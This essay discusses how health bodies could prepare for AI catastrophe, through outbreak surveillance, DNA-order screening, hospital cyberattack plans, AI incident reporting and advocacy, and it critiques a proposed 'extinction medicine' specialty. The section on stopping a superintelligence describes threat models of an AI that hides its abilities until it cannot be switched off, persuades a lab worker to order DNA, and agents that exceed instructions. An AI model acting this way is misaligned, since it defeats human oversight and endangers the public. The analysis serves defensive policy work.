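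The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that if every option carries some risk of serious harm, a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. He makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. For these, he accepts a large margin of safety, as long as regulators choose the least costly way to get it. Druzin and colleagues rely on this exception for AI.

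The software in the Swedish trial is narrow AI that reads mammograms, and a moratorium on self-improving AGI, like the one Federspiel and colleagues proposed, would not affect it. The trial is therefore a weaker argument against limits on the most capable systems than it first appears. Limits on general-purpose models could delay health benefits, however, because these models may help design new drugs. Suppose future models would save a million lives a year, so that a two-year delay would lead to two million deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.025 percentage points, or of one that kills 10 million by 20 percentage points.

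If the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction by AI is right, the delay would have to remove about a fifteenth of that risk to be worthwhile, whereas at Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent no delay could be worthwhile. The precautionary principle can't be used to determine which estimate is right, but it much more clearly supports measures that don't delay any treatment.

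### What health bodies could do

Five measures are close to work that health bodies already do. The table shows how each could affect the three routes to catastrophe.

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Slow social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak surveillance | Finds a deliberate outbreak sooner | Does the same if an AI system caused it | Little effect |
| Screening of DNA orders | Keeps material from some attackers | Blocks some orders by AI agents | No effect |
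| Hospital plans for cyberattack | Keep care going during an attack | Keep care going if AI agents disrupt systems | Preserve skills that staff might lose |
| AI incident reporting | Reveals attempts to get dangerous help | Reveals agents that exceed their instructions | Reveals patterns of harm among users |
| Advocacy | Presses for safeguards on models | Presses for limits on the most capable systems | Presses for protection of incomes and privacy |

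Outbreak surveillance starts with doctors who report unusual illness and laboratories that identify the cause. Some cities also test sewage. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier will have infected a sixteenth as many people. A pathogen that causes no symptoms for a long time is much harder to detect. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and only routine sequencing would reveal a similar pathogen today. Surveillance is useful even if AI never helps anybody make a weapon, because natural outbreaks will continue.

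Companies that screen DNA orders compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and AI can make this screening less effective. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed the genes for them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. An attacker could also split an order between companies or use a company that doesn't screen. Health ministries can partly address this by requiring the researchers they fund to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders.

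In May 2021, criminals encrypted data belonging to Ireland's national health service. The service shut down its computer systems across the country, staff went back to paper, and full recovery took months. A good plan for such an attack includes backups kept off the network, printed lists of patients' medicines and regular practice. Armitage also warns of attacks that alter records or interfere with monitors. These could be more dangerous than a shutdown because staff would keep trusting false data, so hospitals also need a way to compare their records with an offline copy. Ordinary plans send patients to another nearby hospital, which doesn't work if the same fault has hit that one too.

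AI incident reporting could work like the reporting of notifiable diseases. A doctor who suspects cholera has to tell the local health authority, often before a laboratory has confirmed it. Officials investigate, look for related cases and alert other countries if necessary. An AI version would need a definition of a case, a list of who must report, a deadline and an office with the power to investigate. "An agent entered a computer system without authorisation" would work as a definition, unlike "the model was misaligned", because two investigators would usually agree on whether it had happened. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Health agencies could add reports from doctors, for instance about patients who harmed themselves after long conversations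 with a chatbot.

An incident can't be reported until someone notices it, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own. Those who report honestly can also suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries responded with travel bans. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than a careless rival and look worse as a result. Epidemiologists deal with a similar problem by comparing the number of cases with the number of tests, and regulators could compare the number of incidents with the number of transcripts a company has searched.

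Advocacy has the widest reach of these measures and the least certain effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who come from advocacy organisations, suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, since a headline can make people more worried without making them act.

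The result is awkward for a coalition modelled on the movement against nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners in the early 1980s could draw on memories of Hiroshima and of bombed cities in Europe and Asia. Doctors who warn about AI have no such memories to draw on. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigning on everyday concerns, to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

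That may suit a campaign group better than a health agency. An agency that talked about children's mental health because it wanted limits on superintelligence would be hiding its reasons, and would lose trust if people found out. The resulting rules might not limit superintelligence, either. A law that protects teenagers from chatbots does nothing about an agent that a company uses only for its own research. Health bodies can campaign on both subjects, but they should make a separate case for each.

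### Whether any of this would stop a superintelligence

Most of these measures would fail against a system far better than people at planning and persuasion. The system could undermine outbreak surveillance by choosing a pathogen that spread silently or by releasing several at once. It could persuade a laboratory worker to order DNA for it. Druzin and colleagues add that such a system might hide its abilities until nobody could switch it off, in which case there would be no incident to report.

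Measures that save lives after a disaster would keep some of their value. RAND's researchers thought the main obstacle to extinction by disease was that some communities would isolate themselves. Health agencies know how to organise isolation. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had no known local transmission of COVID-19 for most of the next year and a half. An AI that could physically reach an island could still defeat isolation, though this would take extra effort. Hospitals that can run on paper records would also keep more people alive while engineers tried to regain control, but neither measure would itself restore control.

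Health bodies therefore have more to offer before such a system exists. If agents exceed their instructions more often as they become more capable, incident reports could reveal this while people can still correct the agents. Advocacy might persuade governments not to allow a dangerous system. Both depend on companies and governments choosing to act, which a health body can't force them to do. Its influence on loss of control is therefore likely to be small, which justifies some spending, but only a modest amount.

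### Extinction medicine

The most ambitious proposal is a new medical specialty. Kellis (2025), in *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?*, starts with an imaginary paediatrician, Dr B, whose patients are anxious about climate change. When Dr B raises the subject at a meeting of the state medical association, several colleagues throw up their hands and leave. Dr B wonders whether to give up ordinary medicine and work on threats to humanity. Kellis wants doctors to be able to do that work within the profession.

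Kellis argues mainly that doctors must prevent what they cannot cure, and nobody can cure extinction. Medicine may also add to the danger, since health care produces about 4.4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. People who work to protect humanity from extinction need no training, even though a surgeon trains for nearly a decade before operating. Kellis wants every health professional to learn some extinction medicine, and expects many doctors to take it up as a second specialty, as they do with disaster medicine. The next steps would be a professional society, a code of ethics, a fellowship programme and a journal.

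Kellis is right that nobody has a professional duty to prevent human extinction and that the relevant knowledge is scattered. But the subjects Kellis lists range from volcanoes and nuclear weapons to the ageing of the sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. A team of specialists could cover that range better than one doctor with a second qualification. Medical specialties also usually form around something their members can do for patients. Infectious disease doctors, for example, could identify microbes and later prescribe antibiotics. Extinction medicine has no treatment to offer and no way to find out whether its advice worked, so a certificate in it could make people more confident than their knowledge justifies.

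The proposal contains even less about AI. Kellis writes mostly about climate change and mentions AI only in a list of discoveries that could lead to deadlier weapons. A doctor with this training would still need someone else to tell them whether an AI model was dangerous.

A smaller version would be more useful. Public health and disaster medicine trainees could spend a few days on global catastrophes, including how an AI-assisted outbreak or a failure of shared software would differ from the emergencies they already study. A national health agency could post two or three epidemiologists to its country's AI institute, where they would learn what the newest models can do and tell hospitals what to prepare for. Dr B could apply for one of those posts without waiting for a new specialty.
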